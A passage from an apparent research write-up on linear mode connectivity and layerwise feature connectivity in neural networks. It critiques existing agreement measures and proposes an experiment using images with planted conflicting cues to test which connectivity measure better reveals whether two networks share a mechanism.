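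However, requiring every copy to be right is a test that gets stricter with each copy. If 20 networks are each 95% accurate and make independent errors, all of them will be right on only 36% of the examples. The comparison between hulls has a similar problem. Any example shared by all the hulls is also shared within each hull, so the number shared between hulls can't be larger. Comparing equal numbers of networks from the same hull and from different hulls would be fairer.

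The results are also consistent with LLFC. Accuracy was higher inside a hull than at its corners, and if LLFC makes the averaged copies act like an ensemble, this gain requires the copies to make different mistakes. But the results count against treating connectivity as evidence that A and B are alike.

Two networks can also make different predictions while using the same mechanism, since they may rely on the same cue and disagree only about borderline examples. Conversely, the MNLI networks mostly agree in their predictions, even though some rely much more on shared words than others. Given their accuracy and 93.1% agreement, both networks in an average pair must be right on at least about 77% of the examples.

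In later experiments, Yunis and his colleagues found that spawned networks that were linearly connected also shared a small number of the leading singular vectors of their weights. Control networks with the same split time and later batch order but different early training had neither linear connectivity nor shared singular vectors. Early training may determine both the leading singular vectors and the region where a run ends, but two networks that share those vectors may still rely on different cues.

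### A test that would separate the two predictors

A useful experiment would include pairs for which LMC gives the wrong answer about mechanisms. If every pair with a shared mechanism were connected and every other pair had a barrier, LLFC could not do better. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Plant two cues of similar difficulty in a set of images. Train some pairs of networks to rely on the same cue, and others to rely on different cues by making one cue random in each network's data. Vary the length of shared early training to try to get pairs with and without barriers in both groups.
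2. Confirm what each network relies on, using images where the two cues indicate different classes.
3. Align the neurons on images where the cues agree, and repeat the alignment on images where they conflict.
4. At several values of $\alpha$, measure the features of A, B and the interpolated network at every layer, on both kinds of images.
5. Measure the loss barrier on the same images and compare how well each measure identifies the pairs that rely on different cues.

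Yunis describes a suitable check for the second step. He used images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR photograph, then swapped the classes of one half. A network that relies only on the digits gets every image wrong when the digits are swapped. Ordinary training produced networks that relied on the digits, while repeated rounds of a modified training method made them rely heavily on the photographs. The two methods could therefore produce networks that use different mechanisms from the same training data.

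For the fourth step, researchers could subtract each neuron's mean and fit

$$h_\alpha \approx a\,h_A + b\,h_B.$$

Suppose we fit $h_\alpha$ as $a h_A + b h_B$ at each layer. LLFC predicts that $a/b = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$ at every layer and that the residual is small. If A and B used separate neurons, the residual would also be small, but the ratio would grow with depth. The fit is unreliable when A's and B's features are nearly parallel, so it should use inputs on which their features differ.

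LLFC and LMC have to be tested on the same images. Otherwise, LLFC might appear better only because researchers tested it on conflicting cues and tested LMC on ordinary data. Images with conflicting cues have no single correct class, so researchers could measure the barrier once using the first cue's class as the label and again using the second's. With either label, A and B may have very different error rates, but Zhou and colleagues define LMC only for networks with similar error rates. It would therefore be better to measure how far the loss rises above the straight line between the endpoint losses.

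LLFC would be the better predictor if, among pairs of networks without a loss barrier, those whose two networks rely on different cues consistently had a larger feature mismatch. The analysis should also account for the distance between the weights, which predicted about as well as barriers did in the experiments of Juneja and colleagues. Conflicting cues make an image unfamiliar, which could disturb feature averaging by itself. Images with a different unfamiliar change, such as a random patch unrelated to either cue, would be a control.

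Once researchers have images with conflicting cues, a simpler test is to compare A's and B's answers directly, without averaging any weights. LLFC would be most useful if measurements on ordinary images could predict how A and B will differ when the cues conflict. The small ReLU network shows that this can't always work, because its two versions have identical features whenever the cues agree.
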